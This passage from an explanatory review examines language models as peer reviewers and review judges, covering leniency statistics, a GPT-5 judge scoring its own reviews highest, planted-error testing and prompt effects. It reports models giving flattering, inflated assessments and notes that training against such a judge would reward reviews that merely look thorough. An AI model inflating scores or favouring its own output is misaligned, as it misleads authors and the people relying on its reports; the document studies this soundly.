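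The highest reported rate of over-approval comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 older ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The model was lenient on average, with a mean score of 6.86 compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. Its scores also varied less between weak and strong papers. For ICLR papers that people scored at about 3.5, it averaged 2.5 points higher, and for those they scored at about 7.5, it averaged 0.3 points lower.

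GPT-5-mini gave 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers (95.8%) a score that the team counted as acceptable. The team counted any score of 5 or more as acceptable because at least 95% of accepted posters had human averages above 5. That cut-off is generous, since Sharma and colleagues treat a 5 at ICLR as a recommendation to reject. GPT-5-mini gave a 3 or a 5 to about 18% of the ICLR papers in the sample. Even if all of those were rejected papers, it still scored more than three-fifths of the 500 above 5. So by the conference's standard, the model approved far too many of the rejected papers, though perhaps fewer than 95.8%.

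Models can also score reviews too highly. Fichtl and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate the quality of each ICLR review from 1 to 7, and told it to be critical where appropriate and to avoid giving most reviews middling scores. GPT-5 gave its own reviews an average of 6.7, Qwen's 5.8, and Llama's and the human reviews 3.5 each. Every GPT-5 review got full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness.

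GPT-5, the judge, may have favoured its own style, but that can't fully explain its high rating for Qwen, whose scores were almost useless for telling accepted papers from rejected ones. GPT-5 was rating the written review, which can be detailed and polite while reaching the wrong verdict. If a developer used such a judge instead of human raters, training would reward reviews that look thorough, whether or not their conclusions were right.

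### Planted errors

A stronger test is to put a known error into a paper. A researcher might change one number so that a table contradicts the paper's main claim, then have a model review the original and the altered copy in separate conversations. The two copies are otherwise identical, so nobody has to decide how good the paper is. None of the studies described above did this.

The model must also review the original copy, without the planted error, because a model that objects to everything will catch every planted error. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 for people, so some would match a planted error by luck. Counting only objections that name the error would reduce this problem. How often the model makes that objection to the altered copy and to the original would then give the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate d′ and c.

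The test can also show whether a lenient review missed the error or found it and didn't lower the score. Suppose two models each review 50 altered papers. One names the error in 40 of them but lowers its score in only 10, while the other names the error in 10 and lowers its score in all 10. Both lower their scores equally often, but only the first result would be good evidence of softening, because the second model missed most of the errors.

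Testing a model reviewer with planted errors has limits too. A contradiction between a table and the text may be easier to spot than a stale idea or a badly designed experiment, and the original paper may contain errors that nobody has noticed. The model may also remember the original. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six out of ten anonymised papers, even though a journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and news coverage had probably reached the training data, so a test should use papers that have never circulated.

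### Tougher prompts and score anchors

The wording of the prompt can change how lenient a model is. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini an example paper for each possible score and told it to be critical. They then left out the examples and, in a separate test, told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee. The table shows how the ICLR scores changed, with averages calculated from the rounded percentages.

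| Prompt | Scored 3 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Scored 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With example papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Without examples | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Most critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The harsh prompt lowered the average score by a full point, mainly by turning 8s into 6s. Almost three-quarters of the papers then had the same score, so the prompt made the scores less lenient but more compressed. The team doesn't report these scores separately for accepted and rejected papers, so it is unclear whether any of the prompts made the model better at telling them apart. In signal detection terms, the harsh prompt clearly moved the threshold but may have left d′ unchanged.

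Details irrelevant to a paper's quality can also move the threshold. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review the same ten papers with and without invented author names and universities. Adding these details lowered its rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

A more direct correction is to tell the model what score the paper should get. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) used 98 health-research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4 in a British university's internal assessment. They gave three Llama and Falcon models the specialists' score for each paper and compared the results with reviews written without it. Accuracy improved in all seven configurations they report. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the share of scores that matched the specialists' rose from 64% to 84%.

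When the team supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's final score matched the supplied score only 32% of the time. A model that ignored the hint and always gave a paper the same score would match 25% of the time, so the models did not simply copy the hint. This may be because the hint works mainly when it is close to a score the model already found plausible.

In the main analysis, a small Llama model working without the hint scored too high in 82 reviews and too low in 68. When given the right score, it corrected about 46% of each group, so it lowered its scores as readily as it raised them. Its written reasons were much less balanced. Across the settings tested, its reviews covered 76–79% of the strengths that the specialists had used to justify a higher score than the model's original one, but only 20–24% of the weaknesses that justified a lower one.

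This comparison is limited because the two percentages come from different papers, few of the papers were poor, and another language model judged what each review covered. But even reviews whose scores had been corrected covered only 24% of the weaknesses, so an author who received one would get the right score without most of the specialists' reasons for it.
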